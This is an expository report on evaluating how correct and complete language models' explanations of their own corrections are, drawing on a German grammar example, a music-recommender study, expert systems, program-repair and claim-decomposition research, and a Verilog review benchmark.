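# Judging a Model's Explanation of Its Own Correction: Correctness and Completeness

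## Two questions to ask of an explanation of a correction

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a vast amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, and people ask them to correct, for example, a paragraph in a foreign language, a program that crashes, or an answer the chatbot itself gave a minute earlier. Here, a correction is a change that a model makes to a text, program or answer to remove an error. The model can also generate an explanation of what was wrong, what it changed and why.

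A reader can ask whether such an explanation is correct and whether it is complete. Correctness is the extent to which its statements are true, and completeness is the extent to which it includes everything important about what it explains. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013), a study of a program that recommends music, summed these up as "nothing but the truth" and "the whole truth". An explanation can be incorrect, incomplete or both, as a short German sentence can show.

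### A German sentence with three edits

A learner of German writes *Ich möchte machen ein termin*. The sentence should read *Ich möchte einen Termin machen*, "I would like to make an appointment". *GEE! Grammar Error Explanation with Large Language Models* (Song, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), the source of this example, proposed a new task in which a language model is given a faulty sentence and its corrected version and writes a one-sentence explanation of each error.

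The correction changes three things. The verb *machen* moves to the end, *ein* becomes *einen*, and *termin* gets its capital letter.

An edit is the smallest part of a correction that needs its own explanation. A program that compares the two strings might report a single replacement of *machen ein termin* with *einen Termin machen*, but no teacher would explain it that way, and Song and colleagues follow the teacher. If a teacher would explain a stretch of text by explaining each of its parts in turn, the stretch contains several edits. If several words share one explanation that can't be divided, they make up one edit. In "I with my puppy go to the store", for example, the phrase "with my puppy" has to move as a block, and that move needs only one explanation, so it is one edit.

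Counting edits takes some judgement. The move of *machen* could be recorded as a deletion in one place and an insertion in another. Song and colleagues prefer to treat it as a relocation, because the learner picked the right word but put it in the wrong place. The count matters because completeness is judged against a list of things the explanation should cover. If the whole German correction counts as one edit, an explanation that mentions any part of it will count as covering all of it.

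Now suppose that a model made this correction and explained it as follows. (The explanation is invented.)

> German nouns are capitalized, so *termin* becomes *Termin*. *Termin* is masculine and is the accusative object of the sentence, so the article has to be *einen*. I also changed *möchte* to agree with *ich*.

Three of the explanation's four claims are true. German capitalises its nouns, Wiktionary lists *Termin* as masculine, and a masculine noun in the accusative, the case of the direct object, takes *einen*. The choice of *einen* depends on both gender and case. *Ein* would have been right for a neuter noun in the accusative or a masculine noun as the subject, so the learner may have had the gender wrong, the case wrong, or both. Song and colleagues give both reasons rather than guess what the learner was thinking, and the invented explanation also gives both.

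The claim about *möchte* is false. The learner wrote *möchte*, and the corrected sentence leaves it unchanged. A learner who trusts the explanation will believe that their correct verb form was wrong.

The explanation doesn't mention *machen*, even though its move is the most conspicuous change in the sentence. Beginners need the rule behind this move early. According to the German lessons of the broadcaster DW, a modal verb (*möchte*, "would like", or *kann*, "can") carries the personal ending and comes second in a simple statement, while the main verb goes to the end as an infinitive. A learner who hasn't met this rule may well write *Ich möchte kaufen ein Auto* next, capitalizing the noun correctly but leaving the verb in the same wrong position as before.

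So the explanation is incorrect because it makes a claim about *möchte*, which the correction didn't change, and incomplete because it doesn't mention the edit to *machen*. Fixing one fault doesn't fix the other. Deleting the sentence about *möchte* would leave only true statements, but the explanation still wouldn't mention *machen*. Adding a sentence about verb position instead would cover all three edits but leave the false claim in place. Song and colleagues asked language teachers to check explanations and gave them a separate label for each fault. A "hallucinated error" is one that the explanation describes but the learner's sentence doesn't contain, and a "missing error" is one that the correction fixes but the explanation doesn't mention.

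### Where explanations of corrections turn up

Much of the research concerns corrections of someone else's work, such as a learner's sentence. In grammar, for instance, *ArabiGEE* (2026) extends the explanation task to Arabic and uses a fixed taxonomy of errors instead of free-form explanations. In automated program repair, a system receives faulty code and returns a patch, often with a few sentences explaining the bug. The system that explains a correction may not be the one that made it. Song and colleagues give the explaining model both the learner's sentence and the corrected one, and their German corrections came from the same collections of learners' essays as the original sentences.

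A model can also repair its own earlier output on request, as when a user writes "check that again" or a test fails and the error message goes back to the model. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveys this practice, called self-correction, and defines it as using language models to refine a model's responses while it is in use, possibly with outside tools or knowledge. Commonly, the model answers, then it or another model writes feedback on the answer, and then the first model uses the feedback to write a refined answer. The feedback is already most of an explanation, and it exists before the change does. In what the survey calls direct refinement, the model goes straight to the new answer without feedback. Any explanation the user asks for comes afterwards, so it cannot have helped cause the change, as feedback could have.

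The remaining setting is the revision that a model makes while reasoning, before anyone has seen an answer. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before giving a final answer, and sometimes the model changes course partway through. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, study these changes, which happen without outside feedback and are often marked by phrases like "Wait... let's re-evaluate". *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026), a paper on training models to reason towards the most likely explanation of some evidence, gives a usable definition of backtracking: the reasoning explicitly identifies an error or flaw and changes direction. "Wait, that's wrong" counts, and so does discovering a forgotten detail. Weighing two valid routes does not count, nor does using "however" without acknowledging a mistake.

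In a chain of thought, the explanation may be half a sentence long, unprompted, and in the same stream of text as the correction. Its completeness is hard to judge because "Wait, that's wrong" leaves out nearly everything a reader might want to know, but the lines that follow may supply it. A reader can compare the German sentence before and after its correction, but in a chain of thought the reader often has to work out first where the correction begins and whether the abandoned step was an error.

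### What an explanation can be true about

A model might typically explain a correction by writing, "I changed *ein* to *einen* because *Termin* is masculine and in the accusative." For this to be true, the grammar must be as stated and the model must have made that change. The word "because" can introduce either a justification, meaning the rule that makes the new form right no matter who wrote it, or a cause, meaning whatever actually led the model to write *einen*. A teacher marking an essay normally means the justification, but someone deciding whether to trust the model with the next sentence has reason to care about the cause.

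An explanation can therefore be true or false about the subject matter, about the edit, and about the model's process.

The subject matter is the thing being corrected, such as the grammar in a language lesson or the bug in program repair. *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair* (Nguyen Tung, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two repair systems explained the same fault. A function was supposed to return a piece of stored text. When the text lay in a single segment, the function returned that segment without checking whether it was null, that is, whether there was anything there. ThinkRepair wrongly explained that returning the segment was itself the mistake, though a lone segment may hold exactly the right content. ReInFix correctly identified the missing null check. ThinkRepair's patch passed every available test but was still wrong. An explanation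 with a misdiagnosis like this one could describe its own patch accurately, line by line, and still mislead a programmer about the bug.

Claims about the edit, meaning what the model changed, are the easiest to check because anyone can compare the two versions, even someone who knows no German. In Song and colleagues' template, a description of the edit comes before "because" and a reason comes after it, so a teacher can reject one and accept the other. *EXCGEC* (2024), a benchmark for explained corrections of Chinese, also separates the two, with one category for descriptions that do not fit the specific edit and another for descriptions that get the linguistics wrong.

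The process behind the correction is harder to check. *Einen Termin machen* is a stock phrase in German, and a model may produce it because it occurs so often in the training text, without using anything like a rule about the accusative. The explanation would then be right about the grammar and the edit, but false if "because" is read as a causal claim. Nobody could tell this from the two sentences alone.

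An explanation is faithful if it agrees with the process that actually produced the model's output. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) identifies the basic obstacle to measuring this, which is that there is no known true explanation to compare with the model's. Terminology also varies between papers. *EXCGEC* uses "unfaithfulness" for descriptions that do not fit the edit, although this category has nothing to do with the model's process. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations of machine-learning models, uses "correctness" for truth about the model being explained, which this report calls faithfulness. Here, correctness also covers truth about the grammar and the edit.

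An explanation can be right on one of these matters and wrong on another. The claim about *möchte*, for example, is right about the grammar but wrong about the edit. *Möchte* is the form that goes with *ich*, so a teacher who read the explanation without the learner's sentence would find nothing to object to. The claim is false only because the model made no such change.

An explanation can also be faithful but wrong about the language. Suppose a model receives the correct sentence *Ich möchte einen Termin machen*, changes *einen* to *ein*, and explains that *Termin* is neuter. If the model made the change because it treated the noun as neuter, the explanation is faithful. But *Termin* is masculine, so both the edit and the explanation are wrong, and the learner is worse off for having asked. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point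 that a model's explanation of its own output can faithfully reflect the reasoning behind a wrong answer, and can also be convincing without reflecting what influenced the answer at all.

Whether an explanation is complete likewise depends on what it is supposed to be about. For the learner, the invented explanation is incomplete because it leaves out *machen*. For somebody studying the model, an explanation that covered all three edits and every rule behind them would still be incomplete if it left out what caused the model to make those edits.

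An explanation's plausibility is how convincing a reader finds it, whether or not it is true. It depends on the reader as well as the explanation. A beginner may find the sentence about *möchte* entirely persuasive, since it has the same form as the three true claims before it and mentions a real rule, but a teacher who can see both sentences will reject it. Herrewijnen and colleagues therefore argue that anyone measuring plausibility should take the reader's expertise into account. Their example is a medical explanation full of technical terms that impresses a layperson but has a flaw that a doctor spots.

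The reader can also be an LLM judge, which is a language model instructed to grade another model's output, usually against written criteria. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, for example, had OpenAI's GPT-4o read other models' reasoning and report whether the answer was correct, whether the reasoning changed course, and whether the change helped. A judge could do a similar task for the German example, marking each claim true or false and listing any edit the explanation leaves out. Like the teacher, it would have the two sentences and the explanation. These are enough to catch the false claim about *möchte* and to notice that the explanation doesn't mention *machen*, but they contain no record of what led the model to write *einen*.

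## Where the two criteria come from

The phrases "nothing but the truth" and "the whole truth" come from the oath that witnesses swear in court, but the ideas behind them come from formal logic, where they are called soundness and completeness. Both are properties of a deductive system, which is a set of starting statements plus rules for deriving further statements. A system is sound if every statement it can derive is true, and complete if it can derive every true statement.

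Suppose a system derives statements of the form "n is even", where n is a whole number from 0 upwards, starting from "0 is even". With the rule "if n is even, so is n + 4", it derives that 4, 8 and 12 are even. Everything it derives is true, so it is sound, but it never derives "2 is even", so it is incomplete. If the rule uses n + 1 instead, the system is complete because it derives every true statement of this form, but unsound because it also derives "1 is even" and "3 is even". With n + 2, it is both sound and complete. It is easy to get one property without the other, since a system can be sound by deriving almost nothing or complete by deriving everything.

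In 2013 Kulesza and colleagues applied both terms to the explanations that software gives its users, and attached the courtroom phrases to them. They used soundness to mean how truthful each part of an explanation is about the system it describes, and completeness to mean how much of that system the explanation covers. Suppose a program picks songs by adding up weighted features such as tempo and loudness. Explaining its choices with a few if-then rules lowers soundness, because the program is more complicated than that. If the program also relies on the habits of fifteen similar listeners, showing the user only five of them lowers completeness, even when every detail about those five is accurate.

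Kulesza and colleagues changed the terms in two ways when they borrowed them from logic. First, they treat both properties as matters of degree, whereas in logic a single false theorem makes a system unsound. Some later work has returned to the strict version. *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates* (2026), which studies explanations of machine-generated compliance certificates, reconstructs the certificate from its explanation and counts the explanation as sound only if the reconstruction contains no incorrect fact. It reports coverage separately. Second, soundness now means truth about the program. This makes soundness in the 2013 sense close to faithfulness, because a music recommender has no equivalent of a rule of German grammar that an explanation could get wrong.

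### An experiment with a music recommender

Kulesza and colleagues wanted to know how sound and how complete an explanation must be for people to understand the program it explains. They built a working music recommender and recruited 17 people aged 19 to 34, none with a background in computer science. Each participant named five artists they would like to hear. The program searched the records of about 200,000 users of the music site Last.fm for the 15 whose listening best matched that list. It picked 20 artists those users often played and collected the 25 most popular songs by each. A classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) then predicted which of these 500 songs the participant would like. It consisted of 100 decision trees, each of which checks a song's features in sequence. The recommender put the eight songs with the most confident predictions on a playlist.

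Every participant received the explanations on paper: a sheet on why the program had chosen each song, a sheet on the similar listeners, and a full list of the features the program could use. The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups, which differed as follows.

| Group | What the song sheet described | Similar listeners shown | Confidence in each prediction | Flow chart of the whole process |
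|---|---|---|---|---|
| High soundness, high completeness | the 100 trees actually used | 15 | yes | yes |
| Medium soundness, medium completeness | one tree imitating the 100 | 10 | yes | no |
| High soundness, low completeness | the 100 trees actually used | 5 | no | no |
| Low soundness, high completeness | a tree with a single feature | 15 | yes | yes |

The researchers made the less sound sheets by training simpler models to reproduce the real classifier's decisions and then explaining the simpler models. The simplest used one feature, so a participant might read that the program predicted they would like a song because of its danceability, and see every other feature marked as unused. Kulesza and colleagues compare this to a film service that explains its suggestions by genre.

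After each song, a researcher asked the participant why the program had recommended it, and the participant filled out a questionnaire at the end. The score for understanding was the number of correct statements minus the number of incorrect ones, converted to a scale from 0 to 10. Correct statements included naming a feature the program used and recognizing that it combined several features. Naming a feature it didn't use counted as incorrect.

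The group with high soundness and high completeness had three of the top four scores. Kulesza and colleagues had expected so much detail to overload people and the middle group to do best, but most of the middle group finished near the bottom. Participants in the two high-completeness groups named an average of 5.5 valid features and 4.6 invalid ones, compared with 4.3 valid and 6.3 invalid in the other two groups. Nobody understood the program perfectly, and the best score was 8.4.

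High soundness looked less helpful. It made almost no difference to how many valid and invalid features people mentioned, and participants with the high-soundness song sheet showed more than twice as many signs of a knowledge gap, such as voicing uncertainty or wanting more detail (7.0 per person against 3.3). But the low-soundness group, whose explanations used only one feature, trusted its explanations least and gave the three lowest ratings. One member couldn't see why the program kept going back to loudness and never used energy or anything else. The trust rating combined answers about accuracy and completeness, which participants barely told apart.

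Every participant also assumed at some point that the program used information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice, even though they all had the complete list of features in front of them. One person read the list several times and still asked whether the program took lyrics into account. So even a complete explanation can fail to convince a reader that it is complete.

### Does completeness matter more than soundness?

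Kulesza and colleagues concluded that it does, and advised designers to give up some soundness but keep completeness when users find full explanations too much trouble. The evidence for this is thin. The study, which the researchers call qualitative, had three groups of four people and one of five, so one unusually attentive participant could change a group's average a lot.

A more serious problem is that the study had no group with low soundness and low completeness. Everyone with the least sound explanation therefore had the most complete one, and everyone with the least complete explanation had the soundest. For example, Kulesza and colleagues report that fewer people understood how the program chose artists as soundness increased. But the similar listeners and the flow chart were the materials that explained this choice, and half of the high-soundness participants had seen only five similar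 listeners and no flow chart, so low completeness could account for the whole pattern.

The same difficulty affects their suggestion that the complicated song sheets drew attention away from everything else. They note that high-soundness participants looked at the flow chart 0.8 times on average, against 1.4 times in the low-soundness group. But only one of the two high-soundness groups had a flow chart. If the 0.8 is an average over both groups, the participants who had the chart looked at it about one and a half times each, no less often than the low-soundness group.

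Two comparisons avoid this problem because they change one dimension at a time. When both dimensions started high, lowering completeness gave scores among the worst in the study, while lowering soundness gave the second-best average. This favours completeness, but each comparison involves eight people, and the two dimensions belonged to different parts of the material. Soundness varied only in the song sheet, while completeness varied in everything around it. The soundest sheet was also the hardest to read because it showed four trees with up to seven features each, while the least sound sheet showed a single feature. Clutter may therefore explain some of the apparent harm from soundness. Not every addition helped, since only two participants mentioned the program's confidence in its predictions, once each.

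The low-soundness explanations in this experiment were also simplifications. The one-feature tree was a crude approximation of the real classifier, but the claim in the German example that the model had changed *möchte* doesn't approximate anything the model did. The study gives no reason to think that such a claim is harmless when the rest of the explanation is complete.

The study also measured what people understood. The researchers had made the explanations, so they knew in advance how sound and how complete each one was. When a language model writes the explanation, an evaluator has to determine both.

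### From two criteria to twelve

Two years later, *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) presented both criteria as design principles, along with a third, "don't overwhelm", which limits the other two. A designer can make a neural network easier to follow by explaining it as a decision tree, but the explanation is then less sound. Explaining a model with 10,000 features as if it used only the ten most important makes the explanation simpler but less complete.

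Their own prototype, which sorted messages into hockey and baseball, avoided the dilemma because it was simple. It used a basic statistical method that counts words, and it started with only ten words, after tests showed that fifty worked no better. An explanation could be true, full and short because there was little to explain. A large language model is too complex for an explanation of why it corrected a sentence to be all three.

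Kulesza and colleagues tested the prototype on 77 people. The 40 who had the explanations and could adjust the words the program relied on scored 52% higher on a test of how the program worked than the 37 who had neither. In this study, participants corrected the program's mistakes by telling it which words mattered. The experiment supports the explanations and controls together but can't show how much soundness or completeness contributed, because the researchers didn't vary them separately.

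*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* later included both criteria in a much longer list. It surveyed papers from twelve major conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of the 312 that introduced a way of explaining a machine-learning model, a third had evaluated it only by showing examples that looked reasonable, and only a fifth had tested it with users. In response, the review listed twelve properties worth evaluating, called the Co-12 because their names all begin with "Co". The first two are correctness and completeness. The review summarizes them with the two courtroom phrases, citing the 2013 study, and takes "don't overwhelm" from the 2015 principles.

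Soundness became correctness, the name most later work on corrections uses. The warning about overwhelming people became a separate property, compactness, and plausibility became another, coherence. Completeness split into two kinds, depending on whether the explanation has to cover a model's internal reasoning or only its output.

The list carries over one limitation from 2013. Its correctness criterion concerns only the model being explained, so the list has no obvious place for a false statement about German grammar. The closest criterion is coherence, which covers agreement with background knowledge. But coherence also covers agreement with people's beliefs, and a learner's beliefs about German are often what needs correcting.

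### The same two faults in expert systems

Researchers knew both faults well before anyone applied the courtroom phrases to them. In the 1970s and 1980s the programs in need of explanation were expert systems, which gave specialist advice using knowledge that programmers had written into them. In 1981 Swartout, in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, examined one that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. Medical students and junior doctors who tried the program wanted to know how it worked and also why its advice made sense. One asked, for instance, why it wanted to reduce the dose temporarily. (The patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to the drug.)

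Programmers usually answered such questions in one of two ways. The first was to write explanations in advance and attach them to parts of the program. But somebody can change the code without updating this canned text, so nothing guarantees that the program does what the explanation claims. In the 2013 terminology, canned text may be unsound.

The alternative was to translate the code, or a log of its steps, into English automatically. Such an explanation always matches the program, but it includes everything the code does and nothing else. When the digitalis program found that a patient had myxedema, a thyroid disorder, its translated log listed four actions. The program had put the condition on one list, taken it off another, set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67, and put the condition on a third list. Three of the four were record-keeping, which Swartout thought more likely to confuse a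 doctor than to help. The log indicated only indirectly that the dose would go down, and it gave no medical reason. The programmer had known the reason but left it out of the code, because the program could run without it, just as a cook can follow a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

As a description of the program's steps, this log is sound and fairly complete, but it leaves out the justification for each step, which a doctor would consider most important. Swartout addressed this with XPLAIN, a system in which a second program wrote the advisor from general goals and a store of medical facts and recorded how each step followed from them. XPLAIN could then look up a step's justification in that record.

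Ten years later Moore and Paris (1991), in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, listed nine requirements and put fidelity first. They argued that an explanation has to reflect the system's knowledge and reasoning accurately to deserve trust, and that the way to ensure this is to build the text from the same knowledge the system uses to solve problems. Completeness isn't one of the nine. The closest requirement is responsiveness, the ability to answer follow-up questions, which lets the user ask for whatever the first explanation left out.

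Moore and Paris's worked example explains a correction. A program that suggested improvements to people's Lisp code recommended replacing the command SETQ with SETF. It explained that SETQ can assign a value only to a simple variable, while SETF can assign one to any "generalized variable". It then defined that term because its record of the user indicated that the term was new to them. The two commands differ in many other ways, but the program mentioned only the difference relevant to its goal of making the code easier to maintain. Moore and Paris were already choosing what to include based on what the reader needed, which is a narrower requirement than describing the whole underlying system.

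### When a language model writes the explanation

A language model generates its explanation word by word, the same way it generated the correction. The explanation is neither canned, since nobody wrote it in advance, nor translated, since no procedure converts a log of the model's reasoning into English. Using one network for both jobs appears to meet Moore and Paris's condition, but it doesn't provide their guarantee, which depended on explicit plans and stores of knowledge that the explanation facility could read. A language model keeps no such record of why it changed *ein* to *einen*, and it is uncertain whether its chain of thought reflects the real cause. An evaluator therefore has to test case by case whether the explanation matches the cause, which the designers of expert systems tried to ensure through the design of the system.

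Completeness is easier to judge when there is a record to check the explanation against. In *Explingo* (2024), a language model receives an explanation produced by another method, which lists the features behind a prediction, their values, and whether each pushed the prediction up or down. The model rewrites the list as prose. An LLM judge then scores the prose for completeness against the list, giving 0 if a feature is missing, 1 if a value or direction is missing, and 2 if everything is there. For a correction, the nearest substitute is a list of edits, which shows what changed but not why.

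Free text also varies in length, which the 2013 researchers had controlled by deciding what each group saw. A longer explanation is more likely to mention something that mattered, but also something that didn't. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) examined how this trade-off affects faithfulness scores and proposed a measure that accounts for different levels of detail. Larger and more capable models scored higher for faithfulness on all of its measures.

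Early work on explained corrections avoided free text. *Enhancing Grammatical Error Correction Systems with Explanations* (2023) introduced a collection of 21,017 examples in which each explanation consists of one of 15 error types and the words in the sentence that are evidence of the error. An evaluator can compare both with the annotators' choices. Later that year, Song and colleagues used full sentences written by GPT-4 instead. Their labels for hallucinated and missing errors cover the same two criteria, correctness and completeness, under other names. Across 692 pairs of German sentences, the teachers counted 15 hallucinated errors and 67 missing ones.

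Program repair researchers kept the names of both criteria. In *Evaluating Explanations for Software Patches Generated by Large Language Models*, Sobania, Geiger and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 explain another program's patches for 30 bugs. On average, 84% of the explanations were correct and 54% were complete. The count was lenient, because one success in three attempts was enough. The patches came from ARJA-e, an older kind of repair program that searches for a change that works.

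In *Leveraging Mutation Analysis for LLM-based Repair of Quantum Programs* (Yoshida, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026), the model made the corrections itself. GPT-5 tried to repair 18 faulty quantum programs and explained each attempt. It repaired 17 of them with at least one of four versions of the prompt. Yoshida and colleagues credit their criteria to Sobania and colleagues and to the Co-12 review, so the criteria trace back directly to the music recommender. Two of the researchers judged 72 explanations on where the bug was, what caused it and what the repair changed. They rated 58 complete but only 28 correct on what the repair changed, the reverse of the earlier pattern.

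Part of the reason may be that they judged the two criteria against different things. They judged completeness by whether the explanation covered all the changes in the patch, but correctness by whether it matched the fix in the benchmark's reference code. If GPT-5 fixed a bug differently, an accurate account of its own patch could count as incorrect. In 2013 both criteria had referred to how the recommender worked.

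## Correctness: when an explanation contains a false statement

The invented explanation of the German correction contained four claims, and the one about *möchte* was false. An evaluator can assess any explanation in the same way, by splitting it into separate statements, identifying what each one is about, and checking it against the right evidence. The evaluator can check statements about the subject matter against a grammar book or, in programming, a specification of what the program should do, and statements about the edit against the versions before and after the correction. Statements about the process need evidence from the model itself, which neither version contains.

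Correctness is then the share of statements that are true, which researchers call precision. Here it is three out of four, or 75%. A stricter evaluator could follow logicians and call an explanation incorrect if it contains even one false statement.

### The split changes the score

The same text can be split into statements in different ways, and the percentage that are true depends on the split. The German explanation has three sentences, two of which are true, so it scores 67%. Splitting it very finely gives seven statements: nouns take a capital, *termin* became *Termin*, *Termin* is masculine, it is the accusative object, the article has to be *einen*, the model changed *möchte*, and *möchte* agrees with *ich*. Only the claim that the model changed *möchte* is false, so the same explanation scores 86%.

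*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect on biographies written by 12 language models. It used FActScore, which splits a text into small claims and reports the percentage that a source such as Wikipedia supports, and compared different methods of splitting. The scores for GPT-4's biographies ranged from 35.6% to 56.1%. Most of that spread came from one method, which used a grammatical parser and produced claims the biographies hadn't made, such as "The bachelor possessed a master's degree". Without it, the range was 51.1% to 56.1%. GPT-4 also scored slightly below ChatGPT with the parser, but above it with every other method. Wanner and colleagues recommend discarding any small claim that the original sentence doesn't support.

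Choosing among sensible methods therefore changed the score by only a few points. But GPT-4's biographies yielded between 36 and 78 claims each, on average. An explanation of a correction may have only four claims, so merging or splitting one affects the score much more.

Splitting can also lose a claim. In "*Termin* is a noun, so *ein* becomes *einen*," both halves are true, so an evaluator who checks each one separately will find nothing wrong. But the "so" claims that *ein* changes because *Termin* is a noun, which is false, since a neuter noun in the same position would keep *ein*.

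Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) built a test around this weakness in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*. They had a language model retell the events from summaries of books and television episodes in a different order, so that true statements implied false causes. In one example, a woman's outing with one man seems to provoke another man's violence, although the violence came first. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, FActScore scored 50.45 at telling the accurate summaries from the distorted ones. The same underlying model scored 64.23 when it judged each text as a whole, which is still poor.

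Those stories implied their causes through the order of events. Explanations of corrections usually state them with "because" or "so". This makes the problem easier to fix, because the evaluator can list the causal link as a separate statement ("being a noun is what requires *einen*") and mark it false. However, *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the work it covers that guarantees that splitting a claim preserves its truth.

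Each statement also needs its own evidence. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting claims into parts made fact-checking more accurate on one dataset when each part came with evidence matched to it. Giving every part the same evidence, collected for the whole claim, barely helped there and reduced accuracy on another dataset. An evaluator who checked the explanation of a correction only against a grammar book would accept the claim about *möchte*.

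### Hard cases

Whether an explanation is judged correct can depend on what it is supposed to describe. The table gives five invented explanations of changes to the German sentence. In the second example, the model has wrongly changed a correct *einen*.

| Explanation | True of the grammar? | True of the edit? | True of the process? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right correction, wrong reason: "I changed *ein* to *einen* because *Termin* is plural." | No | Yes | Only if the model treated the noun as plural |
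| Wrong correction, accurate description: "I changed *einen* to *ein*." | No claim, unless it implies that *einen* was an error | Yes | No claim |
| Useful simplification: "I moved *machen* because German verbs go at the end." | Strictly, no | Yes | Only if such a rule led to the move |
| Irrelevant rule: "I changed *ein* to *einen*. German nouns take a capital letter." | Yes | Yes | No claim, unless it implies that the rule was the reason |
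| Vague statement: "I fixed the grammar." | Yes | Yes | No claim |

When a model makes the right correction but gives a false reason for it, the learner can take that reason as a rule and apply it to other sentences. This will probably do more harm than the correction does good. In teaching, an explanation should therefore be judged by whether it is true about the subject matter, however good the edit is.

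An accurate description of a wrong correction is harder to judge. "I changed *einen* to *ein*" accurately reports what happened, but people normally take an explanation of a correction to imply that something was wrong and is now right, which is false here. The same can happen in programming. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug that the developers fixed by widening the condition under which a program performs a step. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 deleted the condition, so the program would always perform the step. "I removed the check" would be a true description of that patch, but "this fixes the bug" would be false. The evaluator should list both statements, because marking the description false when only the patch is bad would confuse a fault in the correction with a fault in the explanation.

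The rule that German verbs go at the end is false, since the verb comes second in *Ich kaufe ein Auto* ("I'm buying a car"). The rule does put *machen* in the right place, and a tolerant evaluator might accept it as true enough for that sentence. But a learner who believes it may then write *Ich ein Auto kaufe*. The true rule, that the infinitive goes at the end after a modal verb, is only a few words longer. Tolerance is easier to defend when the true version would be very long, as it was for the music recommender with 100 decision trees. Even then, the explanation should make clear that it is an approximation.

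The rule about capital letters is true but has nothing to do with *einen*. Each statement in the explanation is correct when checked separately, yet a beginner could easily conclude that the capital letter requires *einen*. *SoK* discusses the same limit in fact-checking, where a claim can be logically sound and still mislead because readers infer more than it supports. If the explanation presents the rule as a reason for *einen*, the evaluator can add that implied link to the list of statements and mark it false. If the explanation only mentions the rule in passing, the evaluator should mark the rule true and object that it wastes the reader's time.

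An irrelevant statement becomes false when it is presented as a fact about the change itself. *HalluJudge* (2026), a paper on automated code review, gives the example of a model that warned that a change to a program had introduced an SQL injection risk, meaning that an attacker could insert commands into a database query. The change didn't touch any database queries, so the warning was false. A general remark that such attacks exist would have been true but irrelevant.

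### Right verdicts with false reasons

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested how often models reach the right result but give a false reason for it, using hardware designs written in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. The benchmark contains 114 pairs of modules, each with a correct module and a buggy one built to the same specification. Models saw the specification and one of the two modules, then returned a verdict and a short reason. The models didn't repair anything, so the reason corresponds only to the part of an explanation that states what was wrong.

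Twelve models made 1,309 correct detections, in which they called a buggy module buggy. Mahmud then had two other models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, judge the reason given for each detection. The judges received the specification, both modules and the output of the failed simulation, but not the name of the model under review. They labelled a reason "grounded" if it identified the real defect, "spurious" if it asserted a defect that didn't exist, and "vague" if it used only generic phrases. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro broke ties.

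| Model | Buggy modules called buggy (of 114) | Grounded | Spurious | Vague | Correct modules called buggy (of 114) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 113 | 113 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 114 | 111 | 3 | 0 | 15 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 110 | 110 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (thinking) | 111 | 110 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 111 | 110 | 1 | 0 | 13 |
| o4-mini | 111 | 108 | 3 | 0 | 18 |
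| Gemma 4 31B | 110 | 107 | 3 | 0 | 44 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 112 | 107 | 5 | 0 | 17 |
| GPT-5.4 | 110 | 105 | 5 | 0 | 33 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 111 | 103 | 8 | 0 | 61 |
| GPT-4.1 | 112 | 103 | 9 | 0 | 67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84 | 47 | 12 | 23 | 47 |

Overall, 94% of the reasons were grounded. Llama 3.3 70B, an older open-weight model from Meta, was the exception. It called 74% of the buggy modules buggy but correctly explained only 41% of them. Two of its reasons remained in dispute. Stronger models occasionally made such mistakes too. One specification required a circuit to respond only to the clock, but the buggy module also reset itself as soon as a reset signal arrived. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both called the module buggy, but they blamed a legal piece of Verilog and never mentioned the reset.

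The 94% covers only the cases in which the verdict was right. The models also called correct modules buggy 325 times, and the reasons they gave could not identify a real defect because there was none. When those reasons are included, only about three quarters of the reasons given for a "buggy" verdict were grounded. The figure falls from 92% to 58% for GPT-4.1, but only from 100% to 98% for Claude Haiku 5.5. A model that calls nearly every module buggy will catch most bugs, so a high detection rate is weak evidence that its reasons can be trusted.

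In 15 responses, the explanation was better than the verdict. The models had to give the verdict first, and some reached the opposite conclusion while explaining it. Gemma 4, for example, called a module correct, then worked through its logic and concluded that the implementation was buggy. When Mahmud asked for the reason before the verdict, the models got all 15 right.

The judges were imperfect. They agreed on 93% of the reasons, but since nearly all the reasons were grounded, they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was a moderate 0.54. Both judges also favoured explanations from their own model family, by up to 9 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6. All three models on the panel were among the 12 under review, so differences of one or two reasons near the top of the table mean little. However, a human check confirmed 48 of the 50 spurious labels.

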